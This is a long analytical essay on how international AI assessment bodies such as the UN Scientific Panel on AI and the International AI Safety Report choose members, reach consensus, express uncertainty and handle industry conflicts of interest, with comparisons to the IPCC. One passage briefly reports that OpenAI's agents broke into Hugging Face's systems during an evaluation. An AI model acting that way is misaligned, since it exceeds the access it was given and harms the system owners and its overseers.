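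The computer scientists work in a range of fields. At least four study how people interact with machines or with data, and others work on optimisation, software or medical imaging. Only two biographies mention AI safety or alignment, those of Qinghua Lu at CSIRO and Maximilian Nickel at Meta. Bengio also works on safety, as co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to design safer AI. The biographies are only two or three sentences long, so the number of members who work on safety is probably higher, but most did not become known for studying the dangers of frontier models.

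### People who serve on more than one body

The 2026 contributor lists overlap with the July 2025 list of government advisers in at least the following cases. This excludes people who only reviewed drafts informally.

| Bodies | People with a role in both | Names |
|---|---|---|
| UN Panel and International AI Safety Report | 4 | Bengio, Ludermir, Ravindran, Schölkopf |
| UN Panel and Singapore Consensus | 2 | Bengio, Teo |
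| International AI Safety Report and Singapore Consensus | 12 | Barry, Bengio, Bucknall, Casper, Clare, Mindermann, Murray, Ng, Russell, Wong, Yao, Zhang |

Bengio is the only person on all three lists, and he has the most power over the International AI Safety Report. The report and the Singapore Consensus overlap most among the people who write them. Two of the three lead writers of the Singapore Consensus also worked on the report, Stephen Casper as a writer and Sören Mindermann as a scientific adviser. Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the report, contributed to the Singapore Consensus.

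Some of the links between these bodies are institutional. Mila, the AI institute that Bengio founded in Montreal, provides part of the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report and employs Tegan Maharaj, who sits on the Singapore committee. Mila also says it is involved in the UN Panel "at various levels". Amandeep Gill, who runs the UN's digital office, was the UN's nominated adviser to the International AI Safety Report in July 2025. Gill's office helped review the candidates for the UN Panel and now coordinates the Panel's secretariat.

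Four members of the UN Panel, who are Egyptian, Finnish, German and Polish nationals, belong to ELLIS, a European network of machine learning researchers (ELLIS, 2026). Australia's adviser to the International AI Safety Report was Liming Zhu of CSIRO, according to the Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026*. Zhu and his CSIRO colleague Lu wrote an article on human oversight of AI that the UN Panel cites. These ties are not improper, or surprising in a field where the well-known people know each other, but they make the bodies less separate than their mandates suggest.

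### Do experts find the gaps nearest to their own work?

The choice of members can shape the research agenda if funders pay for research on the gaps that members report. Noticing that a study is missing requires knowing the subject well enough to expect it, so experts will tend to report gaps close to their own work, even if they are honest. A panel of economists would ask for better estimates of lost jobs, and a panel of cryptographers would ask for better ways to secure a model's weights.

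In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object that the UN Panel emphasised frontier AI and catastrophic risk and covered the harms of systems already in use less thoroughly. They think these emphases match the research of some of the Panel's most prominent members. They do not question anyone's integrity, but they criticise the Panel for not explaining how it selected and ranked its topics. Without that explanation, readers cannot tell whether the emphases reflect considered judgement or just who happened to be on the Panel.

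The Preliminary Report supports this only partly. Of the eight main findings by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, one is about AI's capabilities advancing faster than efforts to measure and govern them, and one is about AI agents. Four are about the concentration of AI development, unequal access, and what countries need before they can benefit. The other two closely match the work of particular members. One concerns the erosion of a "shared reality", and Ressa is known for campaigning for information integrity. The other covers children's rights, which Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics specializes in. The members also cite at least five works by people on the Panel, including two by Livingstone, but these are very few of the 386 references.

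So the contents do resemble the membership, but the resemblance extends well beyond frontier risk and may have another explanation. Governments were already worried about children and chatbots in 2025, and the UN may have picked Livingstone for that reason. The same worry would then explain both her selection and the finding, and a different expert on childhood might have written much the same passage.

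Climate science has a longer record. In *Patterns of authorship in the IPCC Working Group III report*, Corbera, Calvet-Mir and colleagues (2015) studied the same group as Hughes and Paterson did, the experts who wrote the volume on reducing emissions in the IPCC's fifth assessment. They used CVs to trace where each expert had trained and worked, and mapped who had written papers together. Institutions in the United States and Britain dominated the training. A small number of the experts wrote together regularly, which Corbera and colleagues took as a sign that one community of like-minded experts had influenced how the IPCC defined the reduction of emissions. Europeans often collaborated with authors from Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, while Americans worked more with one another. Economists, engineers and natural scientists were central, and scholars from the humanities hardly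 took part.

Corbera and colleagues concluded that inviting authors from more countries may not widen the range of viewpoints as much as people had assumed if those authors all went to the same universities. *Who writes international climate change reports?*, Corbera's blog post on the study, adds that the shortage of authors trained in the global South may reflect a structural problem that the IPCC cannot solve. The same may be true of AI. Five UN Panel members' biographies list where they took their doctorates, and all five universities are American or British: MIT, Stanford, Tulane, Oxford and University College London. This is only weak evidence, because members may be more likely to mention a degree from a famous university.

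The study gives good support to the first half of the argument, that a diverse list of nationalities can hide a narrow set of backgrounds. It gives less support to the second half, because mapping co-authors shows who was in a position to define the problem but not which questions a different group would have asked. Testing that would require two panels with the same mandate and evidence but different members. The three AI bodies have nearly the same evidence, but their mandates differ too much for anyone to attribute the differences between their texts to membership.

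Crippa and Bayer (2026) argue in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* that a shared nationality between an author and a government can bias a report. They examine this using governments' comments on the draft summary of the IPCC's latest volume on reducing emissions. A limit of two members per country reduces the number of such ties any one government can have, but spreading the seats over 37 countries gives more governments at least one.

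### Breadth and knowledge of frontier models

Tech Policy Press' *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue* warned in advance that the limit on nationality might exclude world-class talent. According to the UN Panel, companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, yet those two countries can fill at most four of the 40 seats. The Panel also reports that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. A body that recruits from everywhere will therefore include many people who have never tested such a model before its release or seen how a company trains one. They may overlook a gap that is obvious to a specialist, or ask for a study that a laboratory has already done but not published.

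The limit excludes fewer people than it seems to, because it is based on nationality. Hoda Heidari, an Iranian member, works at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and Joëlle Barral, who is French, works at Google DeepMind. The UN could have found more frontier safety specialists within its own rules. But the open call covered the whole of AI, and the Panel's mandate includes schools, farms and hospitals as well as loss of control.

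Broad membership also helps to find gaps. Vukosi Marivate of South Africa co-founded Masakhane, a network of researchers working on African languages, and is more likely than a researcher in San Francisco to ask whether safety tests written in English are valid in Zulu. Someone who runs health programmes in poor countries will want to know what happens when a nurse relies on a chatbot that is wrong. These are also safety questions, and few frontier laboratories have much reason to start with them.

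Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that bodies of this kind need both political legitimacy and scientific credibility, and lose authority when the two are out of balance. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that governments stressed different sides of this balance when the General Assembly appointed the panel. The EU spoke of scientific excellence and independence. Uruguay, speaking for the developing countries' bloc, called for fair inclusion, and Iran said that the voice of developing countries must be heard. Even a good list of research priorities will have little influence in India or Nigeria if funders there ignore it because nobody they trust helped produce it.

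The IPCC has slowly widened its membership without losing its scientific standing. In 1990 it had about 100 authors, of whom fewer than a tenth were women and fewer than a fifth worked at institutions in the global South, according to Carbon Brief's *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades*. Both shares have grown since, but both groups are still underrepresented. The UN Panel was far more balanced when it started.

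The two largest AI bodies divide the work in opposite ways. Specialists write the International AI Safety Report, with advice from people from many countries. At the UN, people from many countries do the writing, and the resolution lets them set up working groups and consult outside experts informally. Whoever writes the draft usually has more influence than those who comment on it. Having specialists write therefore seems better for a list of open problems in controlling AI agents, where a wrong technical detail can waste a funder's money. The UN's arrangement is better for deciding which harms deserve study at all, because technical skill does much less to settle that question.

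### What shared members add and cost

When several bodies share members, their work fits together better. For example, it is easier to divide subjects between the International AI Safety Report and the UN Panel with one person leading both. The term "evidence dilemma" appears in the International AI Safety Report and again in the UN Panel's report five months later, so a funder who reads both does not have to work out whether two terms mean the same thing. Experienced members also save time.

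The cost is that the bodies may share their mistakes. Suppose several equally reliable bodies each judge how important a research problem is, and their errors have an average correlation of ρ. Averaging *n* such judgements is then worth only as much as averaging this number of independent ones:

*n*eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Three bodies with no correlation between them count as 3 independent sources. If ρ is 0.5, they count as 1.5, and if ρ is 1, the second and third add nothing. Nobody has measured ρ for the AI bodies. It would be above zero even if they shared no members, because their members read the same papers and rely on many of the same tests. Shared writers probably raise it further.

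The effect of shared membership is probably strongest between the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, where the overlap includes lead writers. If both rank the same problem highly, a funder should treat that as little more than one opinion. Agreement from the UN Panel is stronger evidence because, at least according to the published lists, 35 of its 40 members have no role in the other two. This matters less for frontier risks, since many of the 35 don't specialize in them and may well defer to Bengio, the world's most cited computer scientist.

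## How agreement is reached and what it leaves out

Agreement within a single body should be read as carefully as agreement between bodies, because a body can report that its experts agree after following any of several quite different procedures. One procedure keeps only the claims that everyone in the room will accept, while another lets the chair decide what is right. A funder who takes priorities from an assessment therefore needs to know how its authors settled the text and what happened to dissenting opinions.

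### Kinds of agreement

Under *unanimity*, every member must accept every statement. Any one member can block a sentence, and the others must then either drop it or weaken it until the objection is resolved. Under *broad consensus*, members accept the text as a whole but may privately reject parts of it, so readers cannot tell how many members supported each sentence.

A *majority view* comes from a vote. Voting lets a group say something definite, but the text leaves out the losing side's position unless the rules allow a note of dissent. With a *chair's final decision*, the members discuss the question and the chair decides any points they cannot agree on. In a *report of disagreement*, the writers leave the question open, set out the competing positions and, ideally, explain why informed people hold them.

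In practice, scientific bodies combine these ways of reaching agreement. According to Bommasani, IPCC authors seek agreement through long discussion and do not vote. If they can't agree, they can describe the competing interpretations or record dissent. Governments approve the summary line by line in a separate negotiation.

Other scientific advisers do vote. Under the European Union's *Article 8 Rules of procedure* (2025), the independent experts who support the enforcement of the EU's AI Act adopt their rules by simple majority, and those rules must provide for votes, including by "silence procedure", in which a proposal passes if nobody objects before a deadline. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended a voting procedure for the UN Panel, in which an advisory council would seek consensus on the final report and fall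 back on a two-thirds majority. The Oxford group thought this suitable because an AI panel would cover a broader range of issues than any traditional scientific panel, and because the General Assembly itself requires a two-thirds majority for its most important decisions. The Assembly did not create such a council.

### The rules of the three AI bodies

The General Assembly left the UN Panel to decide how it would make decisions. Tony Oweke explains in the Council on Foreign Relations article that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague resolution. A plenary of all member governments sets the rules of procedure for the IPCC and IPBES, while the UN Panel's rules are set by its two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs.

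In a disclaimer near the front of its Preliminary Report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI states that the text represents a broad consensus and that no member is expected to endorse every point. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous".

The disclaimer does not give the number of members who had to support a sentence for it to be included. Its wording is consistent with a threshold of 38, which would make the report nearly unanimous, or of 21, which would make it only a majority view. Tucker and colleagues ask the Panel to publish its threshold and explain how it handles minority positions. This seems a modest request, since the Panel's task includes documenting scientific disagreement.

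The International AI Safety Report began with more explicit rules, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a set of principles and procedures for the first edition. Under these rules, the chair and secretariat sought consensus among the advisers whom governments had nominated, and the chair decided if they could not reach it. Advisers who still disagreed with a near-final draft could have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. The chair also had the final say on the scope, the choice of writers and the wording. The 2025 edition followed these rules, according to the UK government's notes on the *International AI Safety Report*.

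Bengio and colleagues describe the arrangement slightly differently for the 2026 edition, saying that the writing team "jointly had full discretion" over the content under the chair's leadership and took up reviewers' comments where it thought them appropriate. Bengio, as chair, still has ultimate responsibility for the report, but according to a disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or the governments that supported it.

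This method makes a long text quicker to finish and lets the writers be definite where a committee might not be. It also means that the names on the cover show who took part, but much less about what each of them believes. Global Relay's *First international AI safety report says our choices and judgment are key* quotes the experts behind the first edition as saying that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major".

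Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) used rounds of comment to settle the first edition of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, and Bengio and colleagues did the same for the second. Both groups looked for "points of broad consensus". The 2025 contributors took part as individuals and did not commit their employers. Neither account mentions a vote or a place for dissent, so the drafters presumably judged when a point had enough support.

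Rounds of comment probably make a list longer, because other participants can easily accept an added topic, while removing one offends whoever proposed it. The guide for policymakers in the 2026 text sorts research priorities into seven areas, from cyberattacks to loss of control, but does not rank them, so a funder with money for only two must look elsewhere for help in choosing.

| Body | How it settles the text | What happens to disagreement |
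|---|---|---|
| UN Panel | Broad consensus, with no stated threshold | Members need not endorse every point |
| International AI Safety Report | The writers have discretion and the chair has ultimate responsibility | Under the 2024 rules, advisers could ask for a footnote or appendix |
| Singapore Consensus | Several rounds of comment on a draft | The writers look for points of broad consensus |

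### Ressa's account of the UN negotiations

Maria Ressa gave a fuller account of how the UN Panel reached agreement when its co-chairs presented the Preliminary Report to journalists on 1 July 2026. According to the UN's automatic transcript, she called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She said that 40 scientists from 40 different contexts "build toward the center" rather than drift toward the most alarming claim. The most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation, she said, and the findings that remained were "the minimum we all agree on". The members had written the report in about a month and a half.

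Ressa's description combines two different rules. The minimum that everybody accepts lies at the cautious end of the range of opinion, which can be far from the centre. Neither rule quite matches the disclaimer that members need not endorse every point. Ressa was discussing a long report in a short briefing and may not have chosen the words with these differences in mind.

The text also understates the concern of only some members. Those who think the dangers are small may have conceded just as much in the other direction, so the text may overstate their concern. Earlier drafts would show which way the negotiations moved the wording. Tucker and colleagues have asked the Panel to publish meeting summaries and records of its deliberations, which would help settle this.

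### One panel, four figures

Suppose 40 experts each estimate the chance that a certain kind of AI failure will cause a disaster in the next ten years. Ten say 1 percent, 20 say 5 percent and 10 say 30 percent. They want to publish a single figure.

All 40 can accept the statement "at least 1 percent". The median, the value in the middle when they line up their answers in order, is 5 percent. The mean is

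(10 × 1 + 20 × 5 + 10 × 30) / 40 = 10.25 percent.

A fourth method averages the log-odds. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. For 1, 5 and 30 percent they are about −4.60, −2.94 and −0.85. Since a quarter of the experts gave the first answer, half gave the second and a quarter gave the third, the average is

0.25 × (−4.60) + 0.5 × (−2.94) + 0.25 × (−0.85) ≈ −2.83.

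Converting −2.83 back into a probability gives about 5.6 percent. This is much lower than the mean because log-odds measure differences as ratios. The odds rise about fivefold between 1 and 5 percent and about eightfold between 5 and 30 percent, so the least worried experts' estimates lower the result nearly as much as the most worried experts' estimates raise it.

| Published figure | Result | What a funder learns |
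|---|---|---|
| What all 40 accept | At least 1 percent | Nobody on the panel considers the risk smaller than this |
| Median | 5 percent | Where the middle of expert opinion lies |
| Average log-odds | About 5.6 percent | A compromise between the low and high estimates |
| Mean | 10.25 percent | The figure for calculating expected losses, if each expert is equally likely to be right |

A vote would produce yet another result. Under a two-thirds rule, "at least 5 percent" would pass with 30 of 40 votes, and "at least 30 percent" would fail with 10.

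The first two figures also change little when some members become more worried. If new evidence moved the ten most worried experts from 30 to 60 percent, the panel would still publish "at least 1 percent", and its median would still be 5 percent. The log-odds figure would rise to about 7.4 percent and the mean to 17.75 percent. A panel that reports only what everyone accepts could therefore publish the same sentence year after year while a quarter of its members doubled their estimates.

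The choice of figure can decide how money is spent. Suppose the disaster would cost $100 billion and a safeguard that reliably prevents it costs $8 billion. A government that multiplies the disaster's cost by the published probability gets an expected loss of $1 billion using the floor, $5 billion using the median, $5.6 billion using the log-odds and $10.25 billion using the mean. The safeguard is worth buying only if the government uses the mean, because the other figures all give an expected loss below $8 billion.

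None of the four figures reveals how much the experts disagree, which matters most to someone paying for research. Imagine a study that could establish which group is right, and treat every expert as equally likely to be. Without the study, the government buys the safeguard for $8 billion. With it, the government buys only if the true figure turns out to be 30 percent, and otherwise accepts the smaller risk. Its average cost falls to

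0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 + 0.25 × 8 = $4.75 billion.

The study is therefore worth up to $3.25 billion, though less in practice because no real study would resolve such a question completely. If all 40 experts had said 10.25 percent, the mean would be the same, but the study would be worth nothing because there would be no disagreement to resolve. The panel could convey all this by printing the three groups of answers in one line.

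The example also suggests why people who disagree about a danger may still agree about research. An expert who puts the danger at 1 percent and another who puts it at 30 percent can both support the study, each expecting it to prove the other wrong. Bommasani answers the objection that AI researchers disagree too much for consensus by arguing that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently, and that people with opposed views can still agree on better measurement or on a procedure for reducing their uncertainty. Bommasani's example is the risk of releasing AI models openly. Experts broadly agree that they should measure how much risk this adds to what people can already do, although they dispute the amount. The Singapore writers therefore have an easier task than the UN Panel, because they ask experts to agree on which questions to study, while the Panel needs agreement on the answers.

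### Was the IPCC too cautious about sea level?

Ressa's remark assumes that negotiation makes scientists understate danger. The best-known evidence for this is the IPCC's 2007 sea-level range of 18 to 59 centimetres, which, as Petersen noted, left out faster ice loss. Satellites had shown glaciers in Greenland and Antarctica sliding faster towards the sea, but models at the time could not reproduce this. The IPCC assumed that ice would keep flowing at the rates observed between 1993 and 2003. It added that the top of the range would be 10 to 20 centimetres higher if the flow increased in step with warming. It could not exclude larger values and declined to give an upper bound.

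Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) made this their main example in *The Limits of Consensus*. They argued that a search for consensus draws attention to expected outcomes, and that the numbers for those outcomes then anchor policymakers' thinking. Policymakers also need to hear about the extreme possibilities that a consensus may exclude or play down. Bommasani, who cites the article, explains that authors can agree most easily where they have numerical estimates, so their reports concentrate on those areas.

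Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate Change Prediction*, proposed a broader cause. They reviewed several areas of climate science and found that scientists had underestimated changes more often than they had exaggerated them, a tendency they called "erring on the side of least drama". They attributed it to scientific values such as restraint and dispassion, which make dramatic claims seem less scientific. If they are right, a scientist working alone would show the same bias, and changing a panel's rules would only partly correct it.

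The IPCC's later projections allow a rough test. The table shows its ranges for the highest-emissions scenario in each report.

| IPCC report | Projected rise | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 assessment | 26 to 59 cm | 1980–1999 to 2090–2099 |
| 2013 assessment | 45 to 82 cm | 1986–2005 to 2081–2100 |
| 2019 special report on the ocean and ice | 61 to 110 cm | 1986–2005 to 2100 |
| 2021 assessment | 63 to 101 cm | 1995–2014 to 2100 |

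The bottom of the 2021 range is above the top of the 2007 range. The scenarios and dates differ somewhat, but not by enough to explain the gap. The 2-metre figure that the IPCC published in 2021 is far outside the newer range too, though the IPCC had low confidence in it. Anyone who built a sea wall to the 2007 figures without reading the caveat would have planned for too little sea-level rise.

The 2007 range was a poor guide to the danger, at least by the IPCC's own later judgement. It is less clear that the need for consensus was to blame. The IPCC disclosed the omission, and a single careful author with the same models might also have refused to guess. Petersen offers another explanation, which is that the chapter outline gave modellers the leading part. Consensus, the limits of the models and the chapter outline could easily have worked together, since a number that nobody can model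 is also hard to defend in a meeting.

The omission may even have helped research. The EU later funded ice2sea, a project in which 24 institutions worked on projections of ice loss for the next IPCC assessment. Its organisers cited the 2007 report, which had identified ice sheets as the largest remaining uncertainty about sea level. Glaciologists were already worried, so some of this work would have happened anyway. But the need for the project would have been harder for a funder to see if the IPCC had quietly added a small guess for the ice sheets and published a single range, instead of openly declaring the gap.

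### Does consensus make speculative risks look established?

Some critics of the AI bodies have the opposite worry, that a panel's agreement lends authority to claims with little evidence. In the executive summary of its report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Members can sign that sentence whether they put the chance at one in a thousand or one in three. Readers then hear that 40 experts from 37 countries have warned of catastrophe, and are likely to remember a much stronger claim than the one the experts agreed on.

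Something similar happened with carbon removal, when one modelling group's doubtful pathway gained credibility because the IPCC included it among its standard scenarios. AI may be more exposed to this problem because, as Bommasani points out, its experts disagree most about extreme risks. Tucker and colleagues make a version of the same objection when they complain that the UN Panel gave catastrophic risk prominence without explaining its method.

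Defenders of the AI bodies can reply that leaving out poorly documented harms would also be a judgement, because governments would reasonably infer that a panel had looked for larger harms and found none. The bodies also describe how thin some of the evidence is. In the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues state that the case for risks from future capabilities rests on modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theory, and that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities for loss of control. The UN Panel lists the danger of AI-assisted biological attacks by private groups among the subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions.

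Later events also support the defenders. Within months of that statement about loss of control, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation, and the UN Panel was writing a brief about it. The incident does not prove the larger claim, because a break-in is much less serious than AI systems that nobody can bring back under control, but it does show that researchers would have been wrong to wait for real cases before studying the subject.

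The caveats answer the critics only if readers see them alongside the warning, and the word "may" alone does not convey them. Both criticisms can also be true at once. Negotiation can push a panel's estimate of a risk below what its worried members believe, while a place in the executive summary gives the same risk more attention than its sceptical members think it deserves. Stating the probability, the spread of opinion and the kind of evidence would partly address both criticisms.

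The UN Panel does present conflicting findings on some subjects, including jobs. It reports that employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15 percent relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The Panel suggests that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. It also explains that forecasts of economic growth diverge because economists make different assumptions about how fast firms will adopt AI and how many new kinds of work will appear. At the July briefing, Bengio attributed most disagreement among economists to their different expectations of what AI will be able to do in a few years. Identifying these assumptions gives researchers specific questions to investigate.

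### Words and numbers for uncertainty

Calibrated uncertainty language gives ordinary words fixed numerical meanings. In IPCC reports, "virtually certain" means a probability of at least 99 percent, "very likely" at least 90 and "likely" at least 66. "Unlikely" means at most 33 percent, "very unlikely" at most 10 and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1. Authors use a separate scale, from very low to very high confidence, to rate how good the evidence is and how far it agrees. This lets them distinguish a low probability backed by strong evidence from one that is partly a guess.

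Tucker and colleagues want the UN Panel to adopt language of this kind, and the Panel's executive summary shows why. Its members write that AI "may" have cut the work of screening scientific literature by about 60 percent in some settings, and they use the same word for the possibility of catastrophe. The first claim is a cautious report of something researchers have measured, while the second is about a future that nobody can measure yet.

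Fixed terms would help less with rare disasters, however. All 40 experts in the example above could call their disaster "unlikely" on the IPCC's scale, because 1, 5 and 30 percent are all below 33. The word would be correct for each estimate, but readers would not see that the estimates differ by up to a factor of thirty. A funder might even be reassured, although a quarter of the panel puts the chance at 30 percent. For severe but improbable events, panels need to give numbers, and preferably more than one.

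Numbers can also mislead when small differences compound. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete was doubling about every seven months. By July, the UN Panel was giving a range of four to seven months. Over two years, the tasks would become about 11 times longer at the slower rate and 64 times longer at the faster one. Policymakers who heard only "about every seven months" would not have known how much the projection depended on the exact doubling time.

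The 2026 edition uses four OECD scenarios for 2030 so that its contributors would not have to agree on one forecast. Progress stalls in the first, slows in the second, continues at its recent pace in the third and accelerates in the fourth. Each comes with a historical parallel. The speed of passenger aircraft, for instance, climbed quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off, while DNA sequencing improved at an increasing rate from 2000 to 2020. The OECD considers all four scenarios plausible, and the 2026 edition does not assign them probabilities.

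Scenarios preserve disagreement well because an expert who expects AI progress to plateau and one who expects it to explode can both find their view among them. At the July briefing, Bengio concluded that decisions should hold up in any of the plausible futures, so a funder can look for research that would be useful in all four. But without probabilities, a report can include a weak scenario without saying that it is unlikely. In the first scenario, AI hits fundamental limits after 2025, and the evidence is already against it. According to the UN Panel, the top score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, rose from 19 percent in January 2025 to 88 percent in 2026.

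That score also exceeded the forecasts in the 2026 edition. In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, which tests methods of prediction, experts gave AI an even chance of reaching 55 percent on undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2027 and 75 percent by 2030. AI systems passed 75 percent within months of the edition's publication, and the 88 percent score covers harder problems as well. One wrong forecast cannot establish a general bias, but pressure to agree cannot explain this underestimate, because the experts were answering a survey and had no common text to negotiate. The result fits better with the view of Brysse and colleagues that experts bring much of their caution with them into negotiations.

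Another forecast in the same edition reports two groups separately, showing a gap that an average would have hidden. In a pilot study, people estimated the chance that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20 percent among experts in forecasting AI and 8 percent among superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of prediction. The researchers also asked what people would expect if AI systems came to outperform human researchers on month-long projects. The estimate then rose to 18 percent, presumably among the superforecasters, since the experts were already higher. Most of the dispute therefore seems to be about whether AI will reach that level, which researchers can test by giving AI systems month-long projects.

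## Commercial interests and other stakes

A company can affect a scientific assessment in four ways. It can control access to evidence, employ some of the experts who write the assessment, comment on their drafts, or fund the assessment or the research behind it. For example, researchers need access to the best AI systems to test whether they can complete month-long research projects, and companies decide who gets that access.

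A single rule cannot cover all four. Making members declare their shareholdings, for instance, does not reveal a test result that a company never publishes. Most rules deal with *conflicts of interest*, meaning a job, payment, shareholding or other stake that could bias an expert's judgement or appear to. An expert can have one and still give an honest opinion. A stake matters most when its holder would gain from changing the text and is able to do so. This applies equally to a software company, a charity and a professor who favours a particular theory.

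### Company employees on the UN Panel

According to Tony Oweke of the Council on Foreign Relations, four of the UN Panel's 40 members have their main jobs at big American technology firms. The members' United Nations biographies support his count. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, Joëlle Barral leads research at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, and Silvio Savarese, who is also a professor at Stanford, is chief scientist at Salesforce.

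Three more members work for other companies. Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian state-controlled bank that develops its own language models. Román Orús co-founded Multiverse Computing, a Spanish firm that sells compressed AI models, and Awa Bousso Dramé runs CoastGIS. The biographies of another four mention technology companies they founded or co-founded, the largest being Jian Wang's Alibaba Cloud. These biographies do not mention shares, and a founder who left years ago may own far more of a company than a current employee.

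Whether four people can sway a panel of 40 depends on how many members must agree, which the UN Panel has not stated. If a sentence needs 38 supporters, three members can block it, but if it needs 21, four members can do little by themselves.

Company employees may have more influence over first drafts. In June 2026 Bengio told the General Assembly that the members had divided into seven working groups, largely by their own preference (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). The groups averaged fewer than six people, so a single company employee could write a good part of a chapter that affects their employer. Bengio also said that every member could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings, which offers some protection. But most members already had two or three meetings a week, so they cannot have had much time to check other groups' chapters.

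Employees may also hold back without being asked to. Oweke notes that some of these firms have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff. The best-known case is Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team and left in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google described her departure as a resignation. Employees who remember this case might hesitate to sign harsh criticism of their own employer.

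### What members and donors must disclose

The UN General Assembly requires members of its scientific panel on AI to disclose all financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest when they are nominated and for as long as they serve. Negotiators strengthened this rule after a June 2025 draft, which only encouraged candidates to disclose "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts. The final text drops those adjectives but still mentions interests that "may affect" impartiality, so dropping them probably did little to narrow the rule.

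The bigger weakness is that the resolution does not require anyone to publish members' declarations, and it does not say who should judge them or when a member should stay out of a discussion. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, members also promise, as UN "experts on mission", not to take instructions from any government or other source. This bars them from taking orders from an employer, but a salary or share options can still influence them without any instructions.

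When the Assembly appointed the members, Britain urged them to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. In July, Tucker and colleagues were still asking for similar measures. They want the Panel to publish each member's declaration and set up a standing committee with rules on when members must withdraw, but they say the missing declarations are not evidence that anyone has captured the Panel. Publication would also help the members. Digital Watch reports that Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert nominated by Russia, and a published declaration would have given other governments something to check.

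The Panel's funding raises similar questions. Its named donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic group. The resolution invites companies and foundations, as well as states, to contribute. It also calls for voluntary contributions to be public, which the June draft did not. As Tucker and colleagues point out, the Panel has named the donors without giving the amounts, any conditions, or the split between cash and help in kind. Readers therefore can't tell whether a donor paid for a few flights or for most of the year's work.

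The Panel needs donors' money. At the June briefing, Bengio credited a three-day meeting in Madrid with making the report possible and asked governments to keep paying for such meetings. Tucker and colleagues propose that donors pay into a common pool, so that nobody can trace a donor's money to a particular piece of work. This would reduce a donor's influence over particular subjects, though a large donor could still threaten to leave.

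### Companies as reviewers and contributors

The 2026 International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) lists 18 industry reviewers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as smaller firms such as Digital Umuganda, a Rwandan company that works on African languages. The writers could reject any comment, so no company had a veto.

AI companies make useful reviewers because they know their own systems, but they have more reason to report errors that make them look bad than errors that make them look good. Suppose a draft contains ten errors of each kind, and the companies point out only the unflattering ones. Every correction is accurate and the text has half as many errors as before, but all the remaining errors favour the companies.

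Other reviewers can correct this imbalance if they know enough. Companies may point out mistakes that flatter a rival, but they have little reason to report one that flatters the whole industry. About 30 civil society organisations also reviewed the 2026 edition, though one of them, Nasscom, is the trade association of India's technology industry. The IPCC publishes its reviewers' comments with the authors' replies. If the AI bodies did the same, readers could see whether a company had asked for softer wording and whether the writers had agreed.

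Companies have a larger part in the Singapore Consensus. It lists Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, as a member of its steering committee. The other contributors include staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. All took part as individuals. The companion report on AI agents also draws on developers' accounts of their own safety practices. This is sensible because few others have run such agents on a large scale, but it means the companies help define good practice for themselves.

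### Who pays for the research

An assessment can only review studies that exist, so whoever funds research affects the assessment's contents before the panel members have met. Disclosure rules do not prevent this, and even a panel with no company employees would review research funded largely by companies.

The UN Panel reports that the private sector produced 91 percent of notable AI models in 2025. It also counts 107 such models by country, so if the share applies to all of them, about ten came from outside the private sector. Companies' share of published research is lower. A 2023 article in *Science* by Nur Ahmed and colleagues, which Oweke cites, found that 38 percent of papers at leading AI conferences in 2020 had at least one author from industry, up from 22 percent in 2000. Neither figure covers the grants, computing credits and future jobs that companies offer academics.

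Oweke argues that this money skews research towards commercial uses and away from AI's effects on society. Ressa told the General Assembly in June that the members had felt "the pull of a heavily industry-funded field" and had resisted it. The admission of pressure is useful evidence, because a co-chair had no obvious reason to make it. Outsiders would need to see the drafts to check whether the members resisted.

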